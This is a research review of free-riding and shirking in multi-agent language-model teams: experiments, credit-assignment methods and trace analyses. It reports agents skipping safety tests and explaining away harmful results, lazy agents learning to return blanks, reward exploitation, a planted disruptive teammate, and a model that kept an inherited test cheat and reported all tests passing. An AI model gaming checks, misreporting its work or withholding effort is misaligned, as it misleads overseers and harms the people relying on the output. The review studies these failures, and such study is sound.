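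In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 a patient and discharge costs $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program can meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

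With some models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents did. The share of cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability doesn't always widen the gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harmful results, and what they did about them. Agents in teams were less likely to look for failures in the whole system. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and conclude that it accounts for a substantial part of the gap.

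#### Naming one agent

In the remedies that worked, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it edit any file. In one version, the manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. This version brought teams back to the level of single agents with all five models. Appointing a safety lead without the specification was less reliable with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

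Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

This result fits the volunteer's dilemma. Only one agent needs to test the finished program, and making all eight responsible leaves it unclear which one will. But the instructions also differed in wording. The safety lead had to make sure that the program met the target, which requires testing it. The other coders had to fix any problem they observed, and a coder that never runs the complete program observes none. Instructing all eight coders to test the program would separate the effect of naming one agent from the effect of telling it to test.

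A skipped test is missing effort that matters to users, but the coders may not have been shirking. Each had a module to build, and as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, an agent that stays within its assignment may just be following instructions. The single agent had the whole job, so the two conditions differ in what each agent was asked to do as well as in whether it had colleagues. The safety score also reflects a choice between catching more cases and spending less on treatment, so a team that catches fewer cases could have worked just as hard.

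### A teammate who gets in the way

All the agents in those coding teams cooperated. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, planted a bad member in a team of four agents playing a version of the cooking game Overcooked. All four ran GPT-5.4 mini. They had 180 seconds to make as many soups as they could, and they could chat while they worked. In three-quarters of the 720 episodes, one player had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways:

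- The Reneger promises to do one job and does another.
- The Misallocator takes over jobs that belong to its teammates.
- The Disruptor leaves ingredients in inconvenient places, so that others have to walk further.

None of the three simply withholds effort. The Reneger comes closest to shirking because its teammates can't rely on its promises, but it keeps working on something. The results therefore show how a team responds to misdirected effort and may not apply to a member that does nothing.

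For each type of bad player, teammates named that player as a source of trouble in at least 88% of episodes. This figure may overstate how well they can spot a problem on their own, because the software prompted them to speak when it detected a stall, though it didn't tell them the cause.

Naming the player didn't always help the team recover. Teams' rate of serving soups recovered after they detected the Reneger, but showed no clear recovery after they detected the Disruptor. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to messages that both name the player and describe what has gone wrong, such as that the pot it promised to fill has the wrong ingredients. Teams sent such a message in 61% of episodes with the Reneger and 31% with the Disruptor. This explanation is plausible, but the Disruptor also does a different kind of damage, which might be harder to repair whatever teammates write.

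In nearly half of the corrective messages about the Reneger, the speaker said it would change its own plans, often to cover the neglected job. This was sensible because messages couldn't change the Reneger's fixed behaviour. But a teammate that could respond might learn from being covered for that the work gets done anyway. The experiment can't show whether a shirker would start working once its teammates had noticed.

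Closer monitoring could also reduce a team's output. When Heo and colleagues told agents to identify who was causing each breakdown, it helped against the Disruptor, but teams with no bad member made 37.5% fewer soups because monitoring took up time and attention they needed for cooking.

### Counting the work, alone and in a group

To isolate effort, an experimenter could compare the Baltic sub-agent's work alone and in a group, keeping its assignment, tools and token limits identical and changing only a sentence or two of the prompt:

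1. It is working alone, and a grader will score its findings.
2. Four other agents are covering other countries, and a grader will score each agent's findings separately.
3. Four other agents are covering other countries, and a grader will score only the joint report, which passes if four of the five parts are sound.
4. The conditions are the same as in the third version, but the orchestrator will also read each agent's log.

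If the agent did less work in the second version than in the first, the drop would be an effect of having colleagues. A further drop in the third would be an effect of shared success, and a recovery in the fourth would show that observability matters. The other four agents don't need to exist. The Baltic agent never sees their answers, so it can't conform to them, and they cover other countries, so it has no good reason to assume that one of them has already done its searches.

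The software should log reasoning tokens, pages opened and figures checked against a second source, because an agent's written reasoning is a poor record of its work. Tokens are the weakest of these measures, because an agent may spend some of them thinking about its teammates. It would also help to plant a trap, such as a footnote on a later page that changes the definition of a road death. An agent that reports the corrected figure must have read that far, unless it already knew the answer.

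The experimenter can check whether the skipped work was useful by limiting an agent working alone to ten pages. If its answers are as good as with thirty pages, an agent that opens ten pages in a group is being efficient.

An experiment also needs enough runs to detect a small drop in effort. Suppose a lone agent opens 30 pages on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A fall to 10 pages would be obvious after a handful of runs, but an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27 would require about 175 runs per condition. The sepsis experiment had roughly 30 runs per condition.

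Of the four studies, *Aligning AI Teams* comes closest to this design. It runs the same model on the same overall job, alone and in a team, and records whether anyone tested the result, but each coder's assignment is smaller than the lone agent's. Shehata and Li keep the assignment fixed, but they give groups of two or more a wrong answer that agents could copy. Srinivasan and colleagues have released the software that ran their teams, which lets an experimenter set each agent's model, tools, role and first task separately. Running the four versions with it would mostly require editing the prompt.

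## Training: agents that learn to do nothing under a shared reward

When every member of a team receives the same training reward, each success reinforces an idle agent's blank outputs as well as its partner's work. How easily an agent learns to do nothing depends on how much its own work raises the team's score.

### How a shared reward leaves an agent idle

Suppose agent A alone solves 80% of tasks, agent B alone solves 30%, and the two together solve 85%. Both receive the same reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. When both work, each receives 0.85 on average. When B returns blank answers, each still receives 0.80 on average, so training rewards B almost as much for blank answers as for working.

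Most training algorithms compare each score with an average, so an agent gets no credit just for belonging to a good team. B's incentive to work depends on how much higher its attempts score when it works than when it doesn't. The difference is only 0.05, and pass-or-fail results are noisy. A significance test would need about 900 runs with B working and another 900 with B idle to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For A, whose work raises the team's success rate from 30% to 85%, about nine runs of each kind would be enough. A training algorithm doesn't run a significance test, but it has to learn from the same noisy scores, so B's behaviour can drift for a long time.

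If the training reward subtracts even 0.06 for the length of B's work, doing nothing then earns more reward on average. B's early attempts may also confuse A and pull the team below 80%, in which case training will discourage them before B becomes good enough to help. Sunehag and colleagues described this failure in 2018, in work on much simpler learning agents, and called it the lazy agent problem.

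### Three ways to divide the credit

A developer can try to work out how much each agent contributed, which researchers call credit assignment. In the example, three rules give very different answers:

| | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Remove one agent at a time | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.85 |

Under the second rule, an agent's credit is the drop in the team's success rate when the developer removes that agent. The rate is 85% for the full team, 30% without A, and 80% without B.

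The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits each agent with the average of what it adds across every order in which the team could assemble. A adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.55 if it joins B, for an average of 0.675. B adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.05 if it joins A, for an average of 0.175. The credits add up to the team's success rate, assuming that a team with no agents never succeeds.

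Removing agents one at a time gives a clearer signal, because running the same task with and without B shows directly whether B mattered. If B never turns a success into a failure, about 150 such pairs of runs would detect its contribution as reliably as the 1,800 unpaired runs. The method requires an extra run for every agent on every task, and it doesn't give B a stronger reason to work, because working still gains it 0.05.

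The Shapley value does strengthen B's incentive, since B now gains 0.175 by working, but B's work raises the team's success by only 0.05. If working carries a penalty of 0.10 points, B will still work, even though the penalty is larger than the benefit to the team. A developer could therefore end up replacing an idle agent with one whose work isn't worth the effort.

These ideas are older than language models. Around 2000, Wolpert, Tumer and others trained groups of simple agents with "difference rewards", which compare the team's result with what it would have been without the agent. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which compares an agent's action with the average of the other actions it might have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed. Such methods usually assume a small set of actions that recur often, as Yang,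 Mallick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, but a language model rarely writes the same message twice.

### A team of two that became a team of one

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* found a lazy agent in ReMA, an existing method for training two agents to solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent breaks up the problem and sets intermediate goals, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns until they reach an answer. Every turn receives the same credit, based on whether that answer is right.

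Both agents are the same network with different system prompts. The network did most of the work as the planner, so inability is unlikely to explain why it returned blanks as the reasoning agent.

To measure laziness, the experimenters blocked the model from attending to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. In the untrained pair, both agents' steps affected the predictions. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Besides returning blanks, the reasoning agent often summarised or copied what the planner had written. An instruction to avoid trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence but did not restore the reasoning agent's influence to its untrained level.

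The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0%, the trained pair 74.4%, and the trained pair with the extra instruction 75.6%. Both trained scores differ from the untrained score by only three problems, which could easily be chance. Over seven benchmarks, training raised the pair's average from 50.2% to 52.0%. But the same model trained to work alone averaged 55.1%, so adding a second agent made the system worse.

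#### Does training favour short conversations?

The paper attributes the inaction to a detail of the training algorithm, a multi-turn version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several attempts at a question and computes each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. The multi-turn version applies that advantage to every turn, then divides by the number of turns so that long conversations don't count for more.

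Suppose two attempts begin identically, diverge at one turn, and both succeed. One takes two turns in total and the other takes four. The turn where they diverge gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the choice that led to the short attempt twice as strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so this weighting would favor blank responses.

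The paper's theorem shows that the short attempt produces the larger update unless the long attempt's signal, before the division, is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths. But the theorem doesn't give the update's direction. When both attempts fail, the larger update pushes the model away from the short attempt more strongly, whereas the paper claims that the short attempt is penalised less.

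This error matters because the two effects can cancel. Suppose an agent makes four short and four long attempts at one question, and half of each succeed. Successes have an advantage of +1 and failures −1. After dividing by the number of turns, the two successful short attempts contribute +1/2 each and the two failed ones −1/2 each, for a total of zero. The long attempts also cancel. In this simple case, training favours short attempts only if they succeed more often. Dividing by the number of turns gives more weight to both successes and failures among short attempts, which doesn't by itself explain why an agent would become lazy.

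#### Paying for influence

The paper's own method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds a bonus for influence. For each step, it compares the probability of the next step with and without the earlier one in view. If that probability is 0.4 with the step and 0.1 without it, the step mattered a great deal, and the logarithm of the ratio 0.1/0.4 is about −1.39. Since a single comparison may depend on the exact wording, Dr. MAMR groups steps that express similar ideas in different attempts and averages their values. (As printed, the formula gives influential steps negative values, so the scaling or the weight has to reverse the sign for the bonus to encourage influence.)

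The paper calls this measure "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't test different combinations of agents. It also measures influence rather than usefulness. A confident mistake can change the next step a lot, while a careful check that finds no error may change almost nothing. An agent could therefore earn the bonus by giving useless instructions that greatly change what its partner does, and an agent that checks carefully could look lazy.

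Longer conversations can also lead models to repeat their own early mistakes. Dr. MAMR gives the reasoning agent a restart action, which discards its earlier outputs, gathers the planner's instructions and begins again. Restarting earns +1 if hiding the discarded outputs makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse. This tests whether the earlier work was harmful, but a model could still learn to restart when that work was merely irrelevant.

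The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Dr. MAMR's gains over ReMA are uneven. With the larger model, it raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 45.1% to 57.0%, but a single trained agent did slightly better than Dr. MAMR on MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. AIME24 is a competition with only 30 problems, so the increase from 13.3% to 26.7% represents four more correct answers.

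Removing one component at a time gives some idea of what helped. These figures average the four benchmarks for which the paper reports this test, all with the smaller model:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |
| Without restarts | 47.2 |
| With division by the number of turns | 45.0 |
| Without the influence bonus | 43.6 |
| One agent, trained alone | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 41.0 |

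Without either of the two changes aimed at laziness, the pair of agents is less accurate than a single agent. Removing the division therefore helps in practice, though the theorem doesn't explain why. But the test results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether the reasoning agent became idle again. Dr. MAMR also made training more stable. ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not, and avoiding that collapse may account for some of the improvement.

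Dr. MAMR doesn't need to generate extra attempts, but it has to recompute probabilities with each step hidden, and the developer has to tune the weights on both bonuses.

### Crediting agents by replaying the team

Yang and colleagues propose using Shapley values directly. To find out how a team would have done without one agent, they replay the original conversation up to that agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing agent stays silent or is replaced by a fixed reference model. The developer scores the new result and repeats the process for every possible combination of agents.

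A judge model then labels each message by whether it advanced the agent's contribution, and divides the agent's credit among its messages accordingly. This procedure covers only successful runs. For failed runs, Yang and colleagues propose locating the first error and teaching the model to prefer messages that try to repair it. They report no experiments. Zhang lists SHARP, a 2026 method, as another that assigns Shapley-based credit to individual agents.

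An agent that changes nothing gets no credit, so it is no longer rewarded for blanks. Yang and colleagues add that an agent gains almost nothing by duplicating another agent's work, but this depends on how it duplicates the work. An agent that copies another's message gets almost no credit, because it has nothing to copy once the other agent is removed. But if two agents independently solve the same 80% of tasks, each gets 0.40, even though the team would do just as well with only one of them.

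The main drawback is the amount of computation. Five agents form 32 possible combinations and ten form 1,024, so a large team would have to rely on a sample of them. The credit an agent gets also depends on what replaces it when it is removed. If its removal leaves a gap that crashes the pipeline, the agent gets credit for keeping the pipeline running, however little it contributed. An agent could exploit this by writing its results in a form that only it can interpret, so that the rest of the team fails without it.

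#### Comparing each agent with its own record

Dr. MAS, which Zhang describes as a stability analysis of multi-agent GRPO, normalises rewards separately for each agent. This helps when agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a question and calls in a checker only for the four that have run into trouble. One of those four succeeds, as do all four of the others, so the overall success rate is 62.5% and the checker's is 25%. If rewards were normalised against the team's average, training would, on balance, discourage what the checker did. Using the checker's own average instead reinforces its one success more strongly.

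Normalising each agent's scores separately doesn't identify a lazy agent. If both agents take part in every attempt and share every score, their averages are identical and separate normalisation changes nothing. Each agent's average is also noisier because it is based on fewer attempts, and an agent that rarely helps is not compared with agents that do better.

#### Rewarding the orchestrator

Orchestrators can also learn to create idle agents. If only the final result earns a reward, an orchestrator may never learn that delegating helps. Rewarding it for each sub-agent it starts would encourage delegation, but it could then earn that reward by starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot's parallel-agent training for Kimi uses a three-term reward to guard against this. Zhang considers this training the clearest public example of trained orchestration.

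If the orchestrator were rewarded only for sub-tasks that its sub-agents finish, it would gain nothing from idle sub-agents. It could still split the work into trivial pieces, so a developer would need to check whether the pieces were worth assigning.

### Paying each agent for its own part

*Everyone Contributes!* tackles free-riding by redesigning the reward. Language models work in sequence, and each sees either the previous model's output or everything written so far. The last model's output is the team's answer. In the 2025 preprint, agent i's reward is

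Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + γcᵢ²/B + ρC/n − (P if C < B)

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the agent's work, cᵢ is the score for its own output, C is the score for the team's answer, B is the pass mark and n is the number of agents. The developer chooses γ, ρ and P, which set the bonus for individual work, the shared reward and the penalty for failure.

The central theorem is that if γ, ρ and P are large enough, there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team passes. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent makes its best choice at every point in the sequence, given how later agents will respond.

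The model assumes part of this conclusion. It requires every agent's score to be above zero, so an agent that does as little as possible still counts as contributing. The later conference version of *Everyone Contributes!* defends this assumption on the grounds that language models cannot return a null response to a question, but ReMA's blank responses are a counterexample.

The conditions on the reward also remove much of the original problem. Each agent's share of the shared reward, ρ/n, must exceed the points it loses by producing even the last and most demanding unit of quality. If an agent loses 0.2 points for that unit and there are three agents, ρ must be greater than 0.6. Under this condition, the last agent gains from every improvement it can make, because its score is also the team's score. The bonus gives earlier agents a reason to work even if their effort barely affects the final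 answer. But it requires a separate score for each agent, and a developer who can grade every agent's work accurately already has much less of a free-riding problem.

The preprint tested the small models Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM2-1.7B. A controller, trained with reinforcement learning, chose how each model generated text. A sequence of three Qwen copies that saw only the previous output answered 94% of GSM8K questions correctly with the full mechanism and 77% without it. A single copy prompted to reason step by step got 89%, so the sequence outperformed it only with the mechanism.

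The preprint gives no measure of how hard each agent worked, so these scores don't show that the agents had been withholding effort. The controller may have found better ways to generate answers. The order of the models mattered more than the mechanism. When each model saw only the previous output, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 66% to 95%, and the two worst orders put the smallest model last. The full system also used fewer tokens than the other frameworks in the comparison.

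Rewarding agents for their individual scores also encourages them to write whatever the grader scores highly. Under the preprint's formula, an agent gets a bonus for a high-scoring output even if the next agent can't use it. The conference version reduces this risk by replacing cᵢ² with cᵢC, so the bonus also depends on the quality of the final answer. Both versions still depend on the grader to score work accurately.

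### Success without the checks

Rewarding only the team's result can also lead agents to stop doing checks that appear unnecessary. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* shows this with GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's prompt without changing its parameters. The model reads scored records of its own play and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps those that score better. Malenfant applied GEPA to the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, in which agents give up some of their own reward to look up one another's hidden hazards.

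GEPA raised the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1's teams from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid for a lookup fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. All three of Muse's optimised prompts relied on the highest-utility option always being unsafe, and had agents pick the second-highest instead.

This rule prevailed because it scores higher. A pair that knows the pattern can answer its own questions and still make the right final choices, so each agent earns 1.00 point instead of the 0.55 it would get with lookups.

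Malenfant then froze the prompts and changed the pattern. Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on utility, and to zero when the lowest-utility option was always the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these altered games, respectively, so they were not too hard.

The contrast is clearer with Claude Opus 4.8. All three of its optimised prompts produced perfect scores in the standard game, but the model looked up every hazard with one prompt and almost never looked them up with the other two. After the changes, the first prompt still succeeded every time, while the other two failed in the same way as Muse's. A developer could not have identified the reliable prompt from the team's score in the standard game.

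Skipping lookups did not make Muse and Opus less helpful while the pattern held, because a lookup would have given them no new information. The danger is that they would keep skipping lookups after the pattern ended. A research agent trained on questions where the first search result is always right could similarly learn never to open a second source.

### Rewarding the contribution itself

The most direct way to restore lookups is to train a model on examples of them. Training on Malenfant's scripted episodes worked well for SmolLM3-3B, but Qwen3-0.6B learned to look up information without learning to use it well. Its lookup rate rose from 0.4% to 74.5%, yet the information led to a correct choice in only 6.0% of cases, and team success reached 0.7%.

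CREDIT, a method that Malenfant introduces in the same paper, rewards a lookup according to the difference it makes. GEPA still proposes the new prompts, but CREDIT changes how they are tested:

1. It builds several versions of each episode with identical visible text but different hidden hazards. With two agents, either of the two highest-utility options can be unsafe in each case, which gives four versions. No rule based on the visible text can solve all four.
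2. It replays each version with the lookup and with every valid alternative, then subtracts the best score without the lookup from the score with it.
3. It credits the agent with the smallest of these differences across the four versions. The credit is zero if any difference is negative, or if the agent skipped the lookup in any version.

Training has four stages. The first three focus on looking up a hazard, reporting it accurately and using the warning. The fourth combines these steps.

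The table gives the lookup rate in the standard game, followed by team success in all three versions. Each figure is a percentage, averaged over three optimised prompts.

| | Lookups | Success, standard | Success, no pattern | Success, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, GEPA | 0.3 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Muse, CREDIT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Opus, GEPA | 33.9 | 100.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
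| Opus, CREDIT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| OLMo-7B, CREDIT | 99.0 | 42.2 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4B, CREDIT | 92.4 | 26.0 | 40.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, CREDIT | 66.7 | 29.2 | 52.6 | 66.1 |

CREDIT restored the lookups for Muse and Opus, and their success no longer depended on the pattern. The smaller models often looked up hazards but still had trouble acting on the warnings.

A drawback is that agents may now work when there is no need. With CREDIT's prompts, every lookup Opus made in the standard game led to a better result than the best replay without that lookup. Only 25% did so when there was no pattern, and none did when the pattern was reversed. In the reversed game, the option an uninformed agent would naturally choose is already correct, so each agent in a pair could earn 1.00 point without lookups. Opus kept making lookups, which deduct points, and earned 0.55.

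It is also doubtful how much the credit for contributions affected the results. CREDIT stops training once the average of a broader score is high enough, and that score also covers valid formatting and correct use of information. Opus reached that point with zero credit in all 32 validation cases, and Muse had positive credit in only one to six of the 32, depending on the run. The credit rule is very strict because it uses the smallest difference the lookup makes across four versions. An uninformed colleague will often guess correctly in at least one version, where the lookup then gains nothing, so the smallest difference is zero or less.

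Opus needed only one accepted change to its instructions, in the stage that focuses on lookups. The varied episodes and that stage may therefore have mattered more than the credit, but Malenfant did not test these three factors separately.

CREDIT also requires the developer to know the hidden facts, change them without altering the visible text, and replay the episode. That is easy in a game but difficult for a research question whose answer nobody knows. A prompt can also satisfy the training by making the agent always take the approved action, whether or not it helps. Malenfant extended the method to a game about sharing a limited resource, with social welfare as the goal. After training, OLMo-7B used the resource efficiently in 29.4% of games, up from 1.8%, but its team success rate fell from 99.7% to 58.6%.

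## Observation: missing work in the records of pipelines

Multi-agent systems leave records, or traces, even outside experiments. A trace usually contains the agents' messages, their tool calls and what the tools returned. If sub-agents withhold effort in ordinary use, some traces should show missing checks and searches that stopped too soon, but agents that are doing their best leave gaps like these too.

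### Labelling what went wrong

Several studies build on a catalogue of failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 as MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and six human experts labelled what went wrong. The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The experts refined the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.)

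Some of these labels could include shirking, because they cover agents that stop early, skip or only half-complete a check, or keep information from a colleague. Close agreement among trained readers means that they recognise the same events in a trace, but it doesn't establish why those events happened.

Suppose the sub-agent covering the Baltic countries stops after four pages and misses a figure. It may have thought the fourth page answered the question, run out of tokens, or left the work to other agents. It may also have had nothing worth doing, if training rewarded the orchestrator just for starting sub-agents. A reader could label the trace "stopped early" in all of these cases. A single trace isn't enough to test for shirking, because the test requires comparing the agent with the same agent working alone and changing the incentives or observability.

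*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a real example of this ambiguity. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones settled on a confident number without verifying that the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence. Under MAST this is inadequate checking, but the later agents may have skipped a check they should have made or may never have been assigned it. In another case, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view, which looks more like conformity.

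The meaning of a label also depends on whom the agent works for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents that have separate principals and private information, and notes that the same act can be faithful to one principal and a failure for another. For example, an agent that hides its client's price limit from another company's agent is withholding information, but it does so to serve its client.

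Automated labelling is also difficult. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without an error signal. Three additional judge models, given the final response and the correct answer, disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. Full traces might have helped, since a final response shows very little of the work behind it.

A collection of failed runs also leaves out any free-riding that the rest of the team makes up for. If four of the five parts of the report on traffic deaths are sound, the report passes and nobody has a reason to investigate the fifth agent. Anyone looking for free-riding in traces therefore has to read the successful runs too.

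### Tracing an answer through three agents

Responsibility is easier to assign when every agent has to commit to an answer. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) records each handoff in a pipeline of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and works on the question, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles in eight combinations and tested them on 673 questions.

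Comparing each recorded answer with the answer key shows which agent introduced or corrected an error. An agent "repairs" when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and "harms" when it does the reverse. If the final answer is wrong, the blame goes to the last agent that turned a right answer into a wrong one, or to the planner if all three agents were wrong.

This rule can't detect an idle critic. A critic that copies the executor's answer every time does no harm and is never blamed, however many errors it lets through. Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence over whether the pipeline fails, but that result follows partly from the rule itself, which assigns blame to the planner whenever no agent repairs the planner's mistake.

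An idle critic would have a repair rate of zero, but a low rate doesn't prove idleness, because the rates appear to be shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair. As executor, Claude repaired 10.0% and Gemini 1.3%, but Claude had more mistakes to fix because it sometimes followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and Gemini never did.

Barrak also compared the recorded pipeline, which validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format, with a simple one that only passed answers along. The recorded pipeline was more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons, by as much as 36 percentage points. The table gives accuracy (%) on exam questions (AGIEval) and programming questions (PythonIO) when one model filled all three roles. The third column covers every recorded pipeline in which that model was the planner.

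| | Model alone | Simple pipeline | Planner's first answer, recorded pipelines | Final answer, recorded pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 43.7 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o, PythonIO | 69.3 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet, AGIEval | 58.2 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, PythonIO | 53.5 | 61.4 | 96.1 | 97.6 |

Claude's accuracy on PythonIO was 53.5% alone and 96.1% as a planner, so nearly all of the improvement was present at the first step. Structured handoffs can't explain that, because the planner answers before any handoff takes place. The recorded pipeline may have prompted the models differently, perhaps by giving them more room to reason before choosing an answer. Later agents did seem to contribute on AGIEval, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 77.2% between the first answer and the last.

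Barrak calls the recorded pipeline "accountable", but assigns blame afterwards from the answer key, which works only where someone already knows the right answer. The paper describes no reward or penalty for the agents, so its results don't show that agents try harder when somebody can hold them responsible. The records are useful for debugging, but the pipeline costs two to three times as much as a single model.

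### Measuring one agent while the team stays fixed

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) control the rest of the team to score one member. They tested 18 models on 240 tasks, each in three versions. The model first works alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where a scripted colleague creates a problem. A task counts towards a model's score only if the model solved it alone, which largely rules out inability as the reason for failing in a team.

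The tasks about taking initiative come closest to testing for free-riding. In each one, the team needs something that is nobody's job, and nobody asks the model to do it. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 72%, and Grok 4.7 passed 23%. Two open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b, passed none.

The models rarely noticed a need and ignored it. In a closer study of six models, they acted in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed the need, and they never noticed it in 88 of the 91 failures. This is evidence against their knowingly leaving the work to someone else.

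Noticing can take effort, though, so some failures to notice may be skipped work. In one task, the model buys supplies for a university, and a supplier announces that its prices will rise on Monday. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times and protected its own orders, but never opened the team's queue, which held an absent colleague's order for £18,640. GPT-6 Astra checked the queue and placed the colleague's order early, saving the team £1,677.

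The three closed models in the closer study also helped less on busy days, when they had work of their own and the shared workspace was full. They took the initiative in 72% of runs on those days and 92% on quiet ones. A model with its own work gives up more by helping, as in the games where an agent gives up its own reward. But a full workspace also makes it harder to notice that help is needed, and the comparison changed both conditions at once.

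Token counts can be a misleading measure of how much work an agent does. When Wu and colleagues raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning effort setting, it wrote more but used fewer tools and read less of the workspace, and its initiative score fell by 25.7 points. It never raised the problem in its failed initiative runs at that setting.

These tests don't establish shirking, because the solo version gives the model all the facts. The solo version shows that the model can do the job once it knows about it, but not that it would have looked for the job if it were working alone. A version with the same unclaimed job and no other agents would test this.

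Another set of tasks tests whether a model checks work it inherits. The model takes over from a weaker one that has, for example, cheated on a coding test or written a false record. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. In one takeover, Claude Opus 5.5 called a faulty test a typo, kept the line its predecessor had added to pass it, and reported that all tests passed. The model knew about the problem and didn't fix it, although deleting the line would have taken hardly any work.

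Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed helped mainly with one kind of cheat. An edited test file survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, which suggests that the models had previously failed to find the edit. But code written specially to pass a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22, even though the models had been shown the change.

Across all eight kinds of task, 45% of failures came after the model had recognised the problem. The true share may be higher, because a model could recognise a problem without mentioning it. Many of these failures involve giving in to a colleague, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of shirking. Agents can also make the opposite mistake of helping one another with things outside their remit.

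### Teams that lose without anyone slacking

A team can do worse than a single agent even when all its members work hard, because dividing a job and combining the results also take work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team: those whose members work separately, report to an orchestrator, debate as equals, or combine an orchestrator with direct messages. The study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, up from 180 in its first version.

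Teams with an orchestrator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the success rate fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when agents worked separately.

The traces suggest why. A single agent crafting a wall looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents were doing unnecessary work, which made the team inefficient even if no agent shirked.

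Coordination also takes more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2, a team with an orchestrator 27.7 and a combined team 44.3. Kim and colleagues argue that messages use up a fixed token budget and leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. They say they matched the token budgets, but their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that combined teams used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents.

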